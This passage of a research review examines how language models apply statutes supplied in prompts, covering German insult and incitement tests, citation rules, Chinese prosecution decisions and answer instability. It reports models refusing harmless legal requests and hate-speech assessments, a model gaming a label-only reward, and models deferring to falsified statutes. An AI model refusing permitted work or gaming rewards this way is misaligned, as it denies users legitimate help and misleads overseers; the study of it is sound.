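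Disagreement among the experts who labelled the tweets limits what these tests can prove. The average kappa between pairs of experts was .42 for Italy and .43 for the UK, but only .19 for Greece, where the three split on 48 of the 100 tweets. Two experts saw no clear racial motive in the tweet "Deport them all! #BuildThatWall". The third judged it prosecutable because of the political climate and the reference to the wall on the US–Mexican border. The experts had already studied the legislation, so closer attention to the statute might not have made them agree, and it is unclear why it should make a model agree with their combined score.

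Korre and colleagues also fine-tuned four much smaller models on the same labels, again holding out one tweet at a time. With no law in the input, the lowest errors were 0.54 for Greece, 0.44 for Italy and 0.48 for the UK, all better than the constant guess. LegalBERT, which was pre-trained on legal text, had the lowest error of the four for Italy and the UK but the highest for Greece. The researchers conclude that the two large models relied more on what they had learned in pre-training than on the law in the prompt. They may well be right, but the experiment did not vary those models' pre-training, and a model's failure to use a statute does not show that it relied on pre-training instead.

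*Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023) had already found that models could cite legal definitions without applying them well. It collected eleven definitions of hate speech from Canada's Criminal Code, four Canadian human rights codes and the rules of five social media platforms. Ten volunteers from law schools judged whether posts met these definitions. In a first round of 488 posts, only 22 did, although the source datasets had labelled 39 as hate speech.

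GPT-4, the best model, had a macro-F1 of .414 on three possible answers (violates, does not violate, unclear). Based on the label counts, always answering "does not violate" would score about .32, and GPT-3.5 scored slightly lower. Accuracy makes GPT-4 look better, at 92.5%, because so few posts are violations.

The explanations were weaker than the labels. For a post that called women objects, GPT-4 cited section 318 of the Criminal Code, which concerns advocating genocide. Luo and colleagues included a definition in every prompt, so their results can't show how much the definitions added. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from about 27% to 77% when each prompt included all eleven definitions instead of one, mainly because the model answered "unclear" less often. Its macro-F1 hardly changed, rising from .307 to .315.

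### More law for insult and defamation

Gnadt and colleagues used a much larger dataset of 3,263 real tweets labelled under sections 185 to 187. They tested four open models of 4 to 26 billion parameters with the four grades of legal conditioning, from section titles to six separate prompts. They tested each grade both without demonstrations and with eight, which a program chose in six different ways. The table gives macro-F1 averaged over these set-ups, and the last column gives the four-model average for only the prompts without demonstrations.

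| Law in the prompt | Gemma-4 26B | Gemma-4 E4B | Qwen3.5 9B | EuroLLM 22B | Mean | Mean, zero-shot only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers and titles | .683 | .579 | .529 | .345 | .534 | .458 |
| Description of the offence | .699 | .593 | .588 | .386 | .567 | .509 |
| Six steps in one prompt | .715 | .545 | .598 | .380 | .559 | .466 |
| Six separate prompts | .687 | .639 | .605 | .437 | .592 | .549 |

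Adding more law to the prompt helped on average, especially when there were no demonstrations, but performance didn't rise steadily. Putting all six steps into one prompt worked best for Gemma-4 26B and worst for the smaller Gemma-4 E4B. Without demonstrations, this prompt led Gemma-4 E4B to flag too many tweets (about 65%) and Qwen3.5 too few (about 3%), when 13% were punishable. These flagging rates are estimated from each model's precision (the share of flagged tweets that are punishable) and recall (the share of punishable tweets that the model flags).

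The limits on the models' answers probably contributed to this. Gnadt and colleagues switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, and limited replies to ten tokens. A model given all six steps in one prompt therefore had to work through them without writing down its intermediate answers. When each step had its own prompt, the program recorded each answer and worked out the result.

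With separate prompts and no demonstrations, Gemma-4 26B gave no answer for 648 tweets. Most of these responses were requests for more information about who "they" or "you" were, which is reasonable for a tweet without context. The researchers excluded these tweets from the score, so the model's .652 in that set-up covers only about four fifths of the data.

Law and demonstrations overlapped in what they contributed. For the four open models, the full results give these averages, where the demonstrations are the labelled tweets most similar in meaning to the one under judgement:

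| | Titles only | Six separate prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | .458 | .549 |
| Eight similar demonstrations | .548 | .614 |

Either addition alone raised the score by about .09, and the two together raised it by about .16. With titles only, GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from April 2026, scored .440, which is lower than a program that answers "not punishable" every time (.47). It caught every punishable tweet, but four out of five tweets it flagged were harmless. With six separate prompts and similar demonstrations, it scored .716. Gnadt and colleagues changed both at once, so their results don't show how much of the .276 gain came from the law. If GPT-5.5 resembled the open models, the demonstrations would account for a good part of it.

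### What labelled cases did without more law

A much simpler program, with no law and no language model, scored .644. It finds the labelled tweet that shares the most distinctive words with the new one and copies its label. Gemma-4 26B beat it in all but one set-up, but the other three open models mostly scored lower. Steigerwald and colleagues note that the tweets come from a single extremist network, and Gnadt and colleagues suspect that they are so alike that shared words reveal the label. However, the program missed 64% of the punishable tweets, more than any of the language models missed in its best set-up.

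When a search program chose the demonstrations, its choice made little difference. For Gemma-4 26B, similar tweets gave an average score of .709 and random ones .696. A fixed set worked better. The researchers tested each of 30 random sets of eight on 300 labelled tweets and kept the best, which scored .754 with the six steps in one prompt. This is the highest score in the study, although some of the tweets used to pick the set may also have been used to calculate it.

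The mix of labels mattered more. The main experiments used equal numbers of punishable and harmless tweets as examples. When the examples matched the true proportions, with about one in eight punishable, EuroLLM's average rose from .451 to .657 and Gemma-4 E4B's from .571 to .677. Neither model gained as much from any grade of legal conditioning. The new mix adds information about how rare the offence is in this dataset but no extra law, so much of the original error must have come from flagging too many tweets. On the contest's hidden test set, however, a version of Gemma-4 26B with the true proportions and a tuned example order scored slightly lower than the default, at .70 against .72.

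Gnadt and colleagues also fine-tuned Gemma-4 E4B on roughly 2,400 labelled tweets per run, keeping the six steps in the prompt. With the same prompt and no demonstrations, the score rose from .420 to .741. The fine-tuned model was far more selective. Of the tweets it flagged, 70% were punishable, but it missed 57% of the punishable tweets. It scored about the same on the hidden test set (.74), while the winning system, which combined nine fine-tuned models, scored .83.

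This is better evidence for the value of labelled cases than any comparison of prompts in these studies, because the model and the instructions stayed the same. But the cases were added in fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that a model needs them in pre-training. The model also learned this dataset's proportions and labelling habits from the cases, along with anything it learned about insult.

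### Why section 130 and insult gave different results

Gnadt and colleagues present their finding as contrary to that of Ludwig and colleagues, but part of the conflict comes from comparing different kinds of prompts. Each of the six steps in the insult prompt includes a definition, such as what makes a group specific enough to be insulted. It should therefore be compared with the section 130 chain that includes definitions, which averaged .24, rather than the bare chain, which averaged .10. On that comparison, the detailed prompt did no better than a short one in the study on section 130, but it did improve results in the study on insult.

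The short prompts also differed. Ludwig and colleagues gave a number, while Gnadt and colleagues named the offence and told the model that it was an expert on defamation. That should have improved the short prompt's results in the newer study and left less room for detail to help, so this difference can't explain why detail helped there.

A more likely reason is how people made the labels. The GermEval annotators followed the same six steps that the detailed prompts contain, including conventions that depart from the statute. For example, the steps treat every factual claim as not punishable, although section 186 covers some of them. A model that knew section 186 well but was given only its title could reasonably flag such a claim and be marked wrong. Some of the gain from detailed prompts must come from telling the model about conventions like this, which it could not learn from exposure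 to German law, but how much is unknown.

The norms also differ in difficulty. The 2024 models failed at nearly all the conduct questions under section 130, and splitting a problem into parts helps little if the model can't answer the parts. But decision steps can help with section 130, since von Cossel obtained large gains from them with newer models and posts from the same dataset.

The 2024 models often refused to answer for safety reasons when the prompt contained several examples of hate speech, which partly explains the average of .05 for examples alone. In the newer study, fewer than 1% of replies were unusable, so examples could help in a way that they could not for Ludwig and colleagues.

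How much the models could reason may also have affected the results. Ludwig and colleagues let their models answer in free text, so the models could reason about a post even with the shortest prompt. Gnadt and colleagues switched thinking off and limited answers to ten tokens, so their models could work through the problem in stages only when given separate prompts. Separate prompts might offer less of an advantage if the same models could reason at length first.

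Two years of progress does not explain the rest of the difference well, because within the newer study separate prompts helped the weakest model, EuroLLM, the most (.345 to .437) and the strongest open model, Gemma-4 26B, hardly at all (.683 to .687). Nobody has run the same models on both sets of posts, or repeated the wrong-section test on models from 2026. GPT-5.5 flagged about two thirds of the tweets when it had only the titles, as one would expect from a model that still treats most nasty remarks as crimes.

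## Adding legal rules to the prompt in other areas of law

Results on insult and incitement might not apply to other areas of law, because the elements of these offenses are unusually open to interpretation and even lawyers label the same posts differently. Many other legal questions have firmer answers. For example, whether a US federal court can hear a dispute may depend on a dollar amount, and a citation can be checked against the manual. Adding the rule to the prompt has brought larger gains in some of these areas, including a rise of 21 percentage points in citation formatting. In others it has made little difference, or has improved results on one kind of case and worsened them on another.

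### Naming a rule and stating it

In 2023, Guha and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 could apply certain legal rules when the prompt only named them. For a selection of LegalBench tasks, they compared two zero-shot prompts. One contained only the name of the rule, as in the question of whether the facts give rise to "diversity jurisdiction", the power of US federal courts to hear disputes between citizens of different states. The other stated the rule's conditions, in this case that no plaintiff may come from the same state as any defendant and that more than $75,000 must be at stake.

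Adding the rule to the prompt clearly helped on at least four tasks: two on diversity jurisdiction, one on whether the Uniform Commercial Code or the common law governs a contract, and one on how distinctive a trademark is. On the other tasks it made little difference or lowered the score. Guha and colleagues suggest that a description helps most when the rule is rare in pre-training text, which would be evidence that exposure in training matters. They could not check this because OpenAI has not disclosed GPT-3.5's training data. Another explanation they offer is that some fact patterns were too hard for the model with either prompt.

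Their results on hearsay show how much accuracy can depend on the fact pattern. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that a party offers as proof that its content is true, and the prompt always stated this rule. On textbook instances, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were both right 97% of the time. When a party offered the statement for another purpose, such as showing that the listener had been warned, GPT-3.5 was right 25% of the time and GPT-4 45%, both below the 50% expected from random guessing. These groups contain only 29 and 20 cases, but the gap is too wide to be due to chance.

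The wording of an instruction also affects accuracy. Guha and colleagues rewrote the technical instructions for five tasks in plain language. Accuracy, averaged over the classes, rose by up to 21 points on four tasks and fell sharply on the fifth. A model that fails when given the wording of a statute might therefore do better with a good paraphrase, although a simplified version of section 130 hardly helped in the German tests.

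Fei, Shen and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for Chinese prison terms in their benchmark *LawBench*. They drew 500 cases from CAIL2018, leaving out death and life sentences, and asked models to predict the term from the facts and the charge. One version of the prompt gave the number of the applicable article, and the other gave its text. The score depends on the logarithm of the error, scaled so that 100 is best. The table shows the zero-shot results of two multilingual models, two Chinese models and two models specialised in Chinese law.

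| Model | Article number | Article text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| ChatGPT | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen-Chat | 76.7 | 77.2 |
| InternLM-Chat | 63.2 | 67.2 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 77.2 | 75.5 |
| ChatLaw-13B | 76.2 | 73.6 |

Four of the six models did slightly worse with the text. Fei and colleagues conclude that most models could not use the article. But an article usually sets a range of years, and the judge picks a term within it according to the circumstances, so the text could only correct guesses that fell outside the range. The researchers also cut off prompts at 2,048 tokens and put the article at the end, so in the longest cases a model may not have received all of it.

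GPT-4 was the best of the six models at predicting prison terms, although it could hardly recite the law. When asked to write out articles of law from their numbers, it scored 15 out of 100 for overlap with the real text. It may have learned typical prison terms from case reports, in which case it would have been exposed to case types without remembering much of the statute.

*Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026) found much clearer gains on 150 multiple-choice questions about the law of Bangladesh. Six small models answered first without any law and then with five sections of the relevant act, one of which governed the question. On a strict measure of accuracy, which changes the order of the options to guard against lucky guesses, five of the six models gained between 14.7 and 19.3 percentage points. The gains persisted on questions where a wrong option shared more wording with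 the law than the right one did, so the models weren't just matching phrases. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, fell from 28.7% to 27.3%.

The kind of question probably explains much of the difference from *LawBench*, since the governing section can contain the answer to a multiple-choice question, while a prison term depends on a judge's choice. The Bangladeshi result does not clearly refute the strong version of the thesis. Small models have probably seen little Bangladeshi law, but Qwen3.5-4B, which reached 94% with the law in the prompt, must have scored roughly 75 to 79% without it. It already knew a good deal of the law or could work out many answers from the options, so the result does not clearly show a model applying an unfamiliar norm.

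### Whether to prosecute

Lu and colleagues tested prompts on a task that requires more judgement. They collected 4,630 published decisions by Chinese prosecutors, covering 190 charges, and asked models to classify each case as prosecution or one of the three types of non-prosecution: insufficient-evidence, statutory (no crime, or a legal bar such as an expired time limit) or discretionary (a minor crime that needs no punishment).

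On the full dataset, the highest F1 score among the seven models was .93 for prosecution and .83 for insufficient evidence, but only .61 for statutory non-prosecution and .58 for discretionary non-prosecution. Lu and colleagues describe the two low scores as a ceiling and tried several ways to raise it.

One approach was to add legal information to the prompt. Five models each judged 100 cases eight times, with 25 cases from each of the four classes. The baseline prompt only named the four decisions. A longer prompt added the legal basis and a definition for each decision, and another added a solved example instead. The table gives macro-F1 over the four classes.

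| Model | Baseline | With definitions | With an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | .601 | .622 | .592 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | .780 | .790 | .809 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | .581 | .662 | .629 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | .706 | .636 | .720 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | .703 | .740 | .769 |

Each addition raised the scores of four of the five models, but not the same four. Definitions worked best for GPT-5.4 and Claude, and the example worked best for the other three. Some of the gains, such as Gemini's improvement of .010 with definitions, are within the variation between runs.

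Averaging over the five models shows which classes improved:

| Class (mean F1) | Baseline | With definitions | With an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosecution | .71 | .70 | .74 |
| Insufficient evidence | .75 | .79 | .78 |
| Statutory | .70 | .73 | .69 |
| Discretionary | .54 | .55 | .61 |

Definitions helped a little with insufficient evidence and statutory grounds. They barely helped with discretionary non-prosecution, although its definition was the longest and listed factors such as surrender, confession and compensation. The example helped more with that class, raising F1 by .065 to .121 in four models. This fits the idea that lawyers apply open-textured terms by comparing cases.

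Lu and colleagues describe this prompt as containing one case per decision, but their appendix prints only one case, that of a drunk motorcyclist whom prosecutors let off as a matter of discretion. If the models saw only that case, the explanation may simply be that it made them readier to give the discretionary answer. F1 for statutory non-prosecution fell by .03 to .07 in three of the five models, as one would expect if they had started to confuse it with discretionary non-prosecution.

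The evidence for a ceiling is stronger for discretionary non-prosecution than for statutory non-prosecution. In the 100-case sample, no model scored above .72 on discretionary non-prosecution with any prompt, or above .70 when given more room to reason. But Gemini and DeepSeek both scored about .85 on statutory non-prosecution with the baseline prompt, far above the .61 on the full dataset. Most cases in the full dataset are prosecutions, so mislabeling even a small share of them as statutory non-prosecution produces many errors for each rare case that a model correctly identifies. Part of the low score therefore reflects how rare the class is.

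Some mistakes involve law that the definitions didn't cover. In one case, a village officer had faked compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. Gemini recommended prosecution because it treated the officer as a state official, to whom a 30,000 yuan threshold for corruption applied. The prosecutors relied on an official interpretation of the code under which this work did not make the officer a state official. The 60,000 yuan threshold for company staff applied instead, so there was no crime. A better definition of "statutory non-prosecution" would not have prevented the mistake. Gemini needed the interpretation, from its prompt or its training, and had to identify it as relevant.

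In another case, Gemini had all the relevant facts. A driver who had caused a fatal accident had surrendered, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini treated these as grounds for a lighter sentence, but the prosecutors dropped the case.

Lu and colleagues also tried to train a model, Qwen3-8B, to make these distinctions. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward depended only on the format and on whether the label was right. Each run used 2,000 cases from outside the benchmark, and they varied the share of one non-prosecution class at a time, from 25% to 55%. The table compares the untrained model with the 55% runs.

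| Class | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insufficient evidence | .64 | .08 | .24 | .91 |
| Statutory | .42 | .10 | .27 | .43 |
| Discretionary | .37 | .14 | .16 | .95 |

For insufficient evidence and discretion, the model learned to give the favoured label far too often. That earns rewards when more than half the training cases have the label, even if the model doesn't understand the grounds for the decision. For statutory non-prosecution, Lu and colleagues think that the untrained model gave the right answer too rarely to receive much reward for it. F1 fell from .33 to .16 for statutory non-prosecution and from .34 to .14 for insufficient evidence.

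In these runs, the model was worse at judging two of the classes after training on about 1,100 cases of the right type. This suggests that training on labels alone, in unrealistic proportions, is risky. It is weak evidence against exposure to case types in general, because the reward included none of the prosecutors' reasons.

### Following a citation manual exactly

In the 2026 version of their *Bluebook* study, Dahl and Martínez gave GPT-5.6 Sol the parts of the manual relevant to each full-citation query. These excerpts were 17,000 to 67,000 tokens long and included well-formatted examples.

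Dahl and Martínez break the task into three steps. The model has to find the provision that controls the citation, turn it into a procedure, and carry out that procedure exactly. For example, *Roland v. O'Neal* is a 1909 case from the Kentucky Court of Appeals. Under the rule on naming courts, a citation to a state's highest court names the state but not the court. The model must therefore know that the Court of Appeals was Kentucky's highest court until 1976, and write "(Ky. 1909)". In the tests without the manual, a model wrote "(Ky. Ct. App. 1909)", which suggests a lower court.

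With the rules in the prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 42.2% to 63.1%, weighted by how often each type of citation occurs in law review footnotes. Letting the model reason before answering, without the rules, had raised it only to 47.5%. The gain from the rules varied widely by the type of source:

| Source to cite | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Legislative materials | 32.6% | 79.1% |
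| Books, articles and newspapers | 34.7% | 64.7% |
| State statutes in print | 33.3% | 62.3% |
| Federal statutes in print | 44.7% | 72.9% |
| Basic case citations | 50.9% | 69.1% |
| Regulations | 40.5% | 42.9% |
| Short forms of statutes | 57.4% | 59.0% |
| Statutes in electronic databases | 10.5% | 10.5% |

Dahl and Martínez call the improvement modest because more than a third of the citations were still wrong. That is fair if a lawyer has to rely on the model, but 20.9 points is a large effect for adding rules to a prompt. The manual supplied something that exposure to examples in training had not. GPT-5.6 Sol had presumably seen a vast number of *Bluebook* citations in American judgments and articles during training, yet it got only 18.1% of law review citations right without the manual, compared with 47.1% with it.

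The examples in the excerpts may have helped as much as the rules. Much of the extra gain on law review citations came from better use of italics and small capitals, which Dahl and Martínez attribute to the formatted examples. They did not test the rules and the examples separately.

They wrote the rules as a computer program to find out what was still difficult. A language model identified the type of source and extracted details such as the names, volume and page, and the program produced the citation. Given correct details, the program got every benchmark citation right and 98.2% of 228 new ones. Average accuracy across six models rose from 42.6% without the manual to 75.0% with the program, and Claude Opus 5 reached 85.5%.

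Models do far better when they only have to read the query, so much of the trouble lies in working with the rules. The comparison does not isolate the last of the three steps, because the program also selects the provision once it knows the type of source. Almost all the remaining errors come from misreading the query.

### When examples lower the score

Wang, Pobbathi and Chen (2026) report in *LAMUS* that solved examples often made models less accurate. In their task, the model sorts sentences from Texas criminal judgments by role: fact, issue, rule, analysis, conclusion or other. This is further from a legal judgement task than the others are, because the model does not apply a norm to facts. The zero-shot and few-shot prompts both define these labels, and another prompt asks for a short justification of each answer.

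| Model (accuracy) | Zero-shot | Few-shot | With justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 65.4% | 45.8% | 75.9% |
| SaulLM-54B (legal) | 67.4% | 64.8% | 72.8% |
| law-LLM (legal) | 60.1% | 31.7% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 56.1% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| SaulLM-7B (legal) | 52.1% | 21.6% | 38.0% |

All five models did worse with examples. A sixth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 5.4% with every prompt, which suggests that its answers were misread rather than wrong. About 62% of the test sentences are facts, so a program that always answered "fact" would beat three of the five models in the zero-shot test.

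Wang and colleagues suspect that their examples, which came from generic legal texts, did not resemble the language of Texas courts. The mix of labels may also have contributed, because each set of examples had one sentence per category and so didn't show that most sentences are facts. Gnadt and colleagues found that some models judged insults much better when the examples matched the true proportions of labels.

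The size of the loss also depends heavily on the prompt's format. LLaMA-3-8B scored 50.5% with five examples in one test and 65.1% with five in another that used a different template. That gap is larger than the drop from 67.2% with no examples to 53.9% with 100, both using the second template. The results therefore support a warning that examples can lower scores, but not the paper's general advice to avoid them when classifying legal sentences.

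### Where added law helped

GPT-3.5, all the models in *LawBench* and most of those in *LAMUS*, including LLaMA-3-8B and the SaulLM models, are now outdated. The prosecution and citation studies are a better guide to current models. The prosecution study used leading models from early 2026 and the citation study used a later one, though developers have since released stronger models. In the table, "little change" includes differences too small to separate from chance.

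| Study | Added to the prompt | Helped | Little change | Hurt | Age of the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guha and colleagues | Statement of the rule | At least four tasks | Most other tasks | Some other tasks | Outdated |
| Fei and colleagues | Text of the article | InternLM-Chat | GPT-4, Qwen-Chat | ChatGPT, Fuzi-Mingcha and ChatLaw, slightly | Outdated |
| *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* | Governing section and four others | Five of six models | Llama-3.2-1B | None | Mixed: Llama 3.2 is outdated, Qwen3.5 is from 2026 |
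| Lu and colleagues | Definitions | GPT-5.4, Claude, Qwen | Gemini | DeepSeek | Early 2026 |
| Lu and colleagues | Solved example | Gemini, Claude, Qwen | GPT-5.4, DeepSeek | Statutory class in three models | Early 2026 |
| Dahl and Martínez | Rules with formatted examples | Most types of source | Regulations, short forms, electronic statutes | None | 2026 |
| Wang and colleagues | Solved examples | None | SaulLM-54B | The four other models with usable scores | Mostly outdated |

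## What makes the gains unstable

In the Chinese prosecution study, adding definitions to the prompt helped Claude Opus 4.6 and hurt DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The gain from added law can also change when someone rewords the prompt, asks about another norm, or sends the same prompt again. These four kinds of instability have different causes, and each requires a different experiment to detect.

### Model, norm, wording and repeated runs

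The gain from adding legal text to a prompt can depend on the model. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,127 multiple-choice questions on how one act of European Union law affects another, for instance by repealing it or extending its validity. All seven did better with the two acts in the prompt than without them. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B started from similar scores, but Llama gained 21.3 percentage points (46.7% to 68.0%) and Qwen gained 36.1 (43.7% to 79.8%).

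Comparing results across norms, or across elements of one norm, requires keeping the model fixed. For example, the definitions that Ludwig and colleagues added for section 130 helped Command R+ with calls for violence but not with incitement to hatred. They also raised its kappa on sorting targets into protected groups from .15 to .29.

Testing the effect of wording requires a third design, in which only the question changes and the facts, the norm and the model stay the same. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) uses this design to study ordinary meaning, the way a typical speaker would understand a term. American judges often rely on ordinary meaning, and at least one has asked chatbots about it. Fifteen models had to decide whether an insurance policy covered the loss in each of 138 scenarios. In one scenario, a policy covers a sudden flow of water from an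 "internal source", and a sculptor's bathtub full of paint cracks and ruins the walls. The researchers worded the question in nine ways, such as "yes or no", "no or yes", "is she not covered" and "do you disagree that she is covered". In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, the model gave both answers at least once.

That figure makes the models look less consistent than they are, because one deviating answer out of nine is enough to count as inconsistency. A model that answered "yes" to everything would also contradict itself on every scenario, because "yes" sometimes means "not covered". GPT-4 reached the same conclusion under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Four wordings, three of them with "disagree" or a negated statement, account for 67% of the minority answers. Even without those four, the answers were unanimous only 33% of the time.

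Most of the fifteen models had little training beyond pre-training, because Purushothama and colleagues wanted to test whether training on vast amounts of English is enough for a model to learn what ordinary people mean. They also describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider, in which GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still differed from human judgements. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote LegalBench scenarios as a calm or a distressed layperson might describe them. The effect varied across three frontier models, with almost none on at least one, so sensitivity to wording depends on the model.

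The last design repeats the same question without changing it. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 US federal appeals cases in which one of the judges had dissented. They had a model change the names and condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side. Then they asked three models 20 times each who should win. They set the temperature to 0, which makes a model choose the most likely next token every time and should make it give the same answer. Claude 3.5 still picked different winners on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. OpenAI's o1, whose temperature users could not lower, did so on 14 of 50 questions.

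Nobody outside the companies knows exactly why the answers change. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the cause may be small rounding differences between servers or differences in the order of calculations. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, and only 24 questions produced unstable answers from all three. These models are outdated and the cases split the judges, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a current model would change its answer on an ordinary case.

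They do give a rough ceiling for the noise in a measured gain. Suppose that GPT-4o decided every unstable question by a coin flip. Its accuracy on 100 such questions would then vary from run to run with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.43 \times 0.25}{100}} \approx 3.3 \text{ points}$$

and the difference between two prompts would vary by about 4.6 points. The true noise is smaller, because many of the unstable questions got the same answer in nearly all 20 runs. Even so, a gain of two or three points from one run of each prompt means little. Lu and colleagues removed most of this noise from the prosecution results by running every prompt eight times.

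*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) criticises another study of wording, by Jonathan Choi, for reporting how widely a model's answers spread but not how often its verdict changes. The criticism is reasonable, because a model can become less sure of a verdict without changing it. It doesn't apply to Blair-Stanek and Van Durme or to the study of the 2,061 combinations, which both count changed verdicts. But neither of these compared prompts with and without added law, so they offer only indirect evidence of how much the gains from adding law vary.

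### Four causes and what each predicts

There are at least four explanations for why added law helps in one test and not in the next.

- **Habit:** the model ignores the supplied text and answers from patterns it learned in training.
- **Vague terms:** the model uses the text but can't tell whether a phrase like "incites hatred" fits the facts.
- **Safety training:** developers train models to turn down harmful requests, and this makes them refuse to assess hateful posts or treat whatever is offensive as illegal.
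- **Disputed labels:** the model's answers are defensible, but lawyers disagree about the right ones, so its score depends on whose labels the researchers used.

A researcher can separate some of these by keeping the facts the same and replacing the statute with an unrelated one, removing it, or altering it so that a different answer becomes correct. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) used a similar method on 11 tasks outside law. Models did consistently worse when the usual rules no longer applied, which suggests that part of their ordinary performance depended on familiarity with those rules.

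| Cause | Swap in an unrelated section | Remove the text | Falsify the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Same answers | Same answers | Answers still follow the real law |
| Vague terms | "No" where the section plainly doesn't fit | Worse on clear elements, little change on vague ones | Answers follow changed dates, amounts and lists, but not changed standards |
| Safety training | Still refuses or calls offensive posts illegal | The same, unless legal wording triggers the refusals | Still calls offensive posts illegal when the text permits them |
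| Disputed labels | Answers change as the new section requires | Depends on what the model already knows | Errors vanish where the new text leaves nothing to dispute |

Habit and safety training would produce nearly the same results for offensive posts. Separating their effects would require testing on cases with inoffensive facts, or comparing one model before and after its safety training.

### Swapping and removing the law

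The most common test compares a model's answers with and without the statute in the prompt. It is also the hardest to interpret, because if the answers stay the same, the model may have ignored the statute or may already have known the law.

Ludwig and colleagues tested the models by swapping in irrelevant sections of law. The supplied text stopped Command R+ from applying the wrong offence, while Qwen 2's answers changed little. Habit could explain Qwen 2's result, but so could a tendency, learned in safety training, to call nasty posts illegal.

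In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave models the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asked whether the state had violated Article 8, on private life. They then asked about Article 3, on torture, using the same facts. Across six models, the verdict changed in 31.0% to 58.6% of cases. Merely rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts in the five models given that test, so the models were reacting to more than the wording.

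Sadhu and colleagues stress how often the verdict stayed the same, even though the models usually named the right article in their reasoning. They are right that naming an authority proves little. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT mentioned precedent in 99% of its short rationales and human judges in 61% of theirs, but GPT may only have learned how judgments are supposed to sound. An unchanged verdict also doesn't prove that a model is answering from habit, because half the cases in the human rights sample were negative, and if a state violated neither article, "no violation" is correct both times. With 30 cases per model, the percentages are also very rough.

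Another of their tests can be interpreted in two opposite ways. The model reads an excerpt from an American judgment and picks the holding (the legal point) of the case cited there. When Sadhu and colleagues replaced the cited case's name with "Doe v. Roe", the model's choice changed in at most 21.7% of examples, which they interpret as weak dependence on the authority. *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs* (2025) replaced names and citations in a similar task. Macro-F1 fell only from .744 to .728, which the paper takes as a sign that the model was reading the text rather than recalling a memorised case. The second interpretation seems better, because a careful reader can still tell which holding fits from the text around the name.

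### Falsifying the law

In the most direct test of habit, Molfetta and colleagues had a language model rewrite the EU acts by altering dates, changing the scope of provisions, reversing relations between acts or adding distracting material. The new text pointed towards a wrong option without stating it. The prompt allowed the models being tested to discount anything that looked misleading.

| Model | No text | True text | Falsified text |
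|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 43.7% | 79.8% | 17.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1% | 86.1% | 20.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7% | 68.0% | 31.8% |
| Mistral-3 14B | 53.4% | 87.3% | 19.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 53.9% | 88.4% | 13.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6% | 92.5% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5% | 97.5% | 14.0% |

Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and six of the seven models scored below that. GPT-OSS 120B got most of the questions wrong that it had answered correctly without the text, whereas a model relying on what it learned in training would have scored about the same as before. Much of the decline appeared when only some of the passages were falsified. GPT-OSS 20B fell to 35.7% with a fifth of them altered.

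Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the models trust anything that looks authoritative. This is dangerous for a lawyer whose search tool returns a repealed act. However, the same result is encouraging because it suggests that models use the law in their prompts. A model usually cannot tell a falsified statute from one that parliament amended last month, and users want it to follow the amended text.

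Two of the paper's broader conclusions are less well supported. One is that larger models defer more to false authority, but Qwen3 8B resisted it slightly better than Qwen3 4B, and the two GPT-OSS models scored about the same. The other is that the problem is worst in law, but in a parallel test on medical questions, falsified text left four of the seven models with lower scores than in law.

The test covers only questions such as whether one act repeals another or how long an act applies, which depend mostly on dates and explicit provisions. The result counts against habit as a general explanation, but it is consistent with the vague-terms explanation, which also predicts that models will follow a changed date. The studies on sections 130 and 185 did not test models on a falsified version of the statute.

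### Refusals and guilty verdicts

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) found that a single sentence about the user's legal role, containing no law, can greatly increase how often models refuse harmless requests. The study tested four small models of the kind a court might run on its own computers to keep files confidential. Each model received 1,000 harmless requests that look risky, on topics such as violence and sex, preceded by "I am a defense lawyer" or "I am legal counsel working for a national supreme court". Llama 3.1, Gemma 4 and Apertus, a Swiss model, refused significantly more often with either sentence, while Qwen3 hardly ever refused. Gemma and Apertus even refused more often than when the prompt told them to ignore their content restrictions.

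The effect also appeared when the researchers asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of facts in real criminal judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The table shows refusal rates with and without the supreme-court sentence.

| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Apertus 8B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 18.8% → 69.0% | 1.4% → 3.9% | 0.5% → 0.1% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
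| French | 12.5% → 23.4% | 1.1% → 19.3% | 0.4% → 0.1% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
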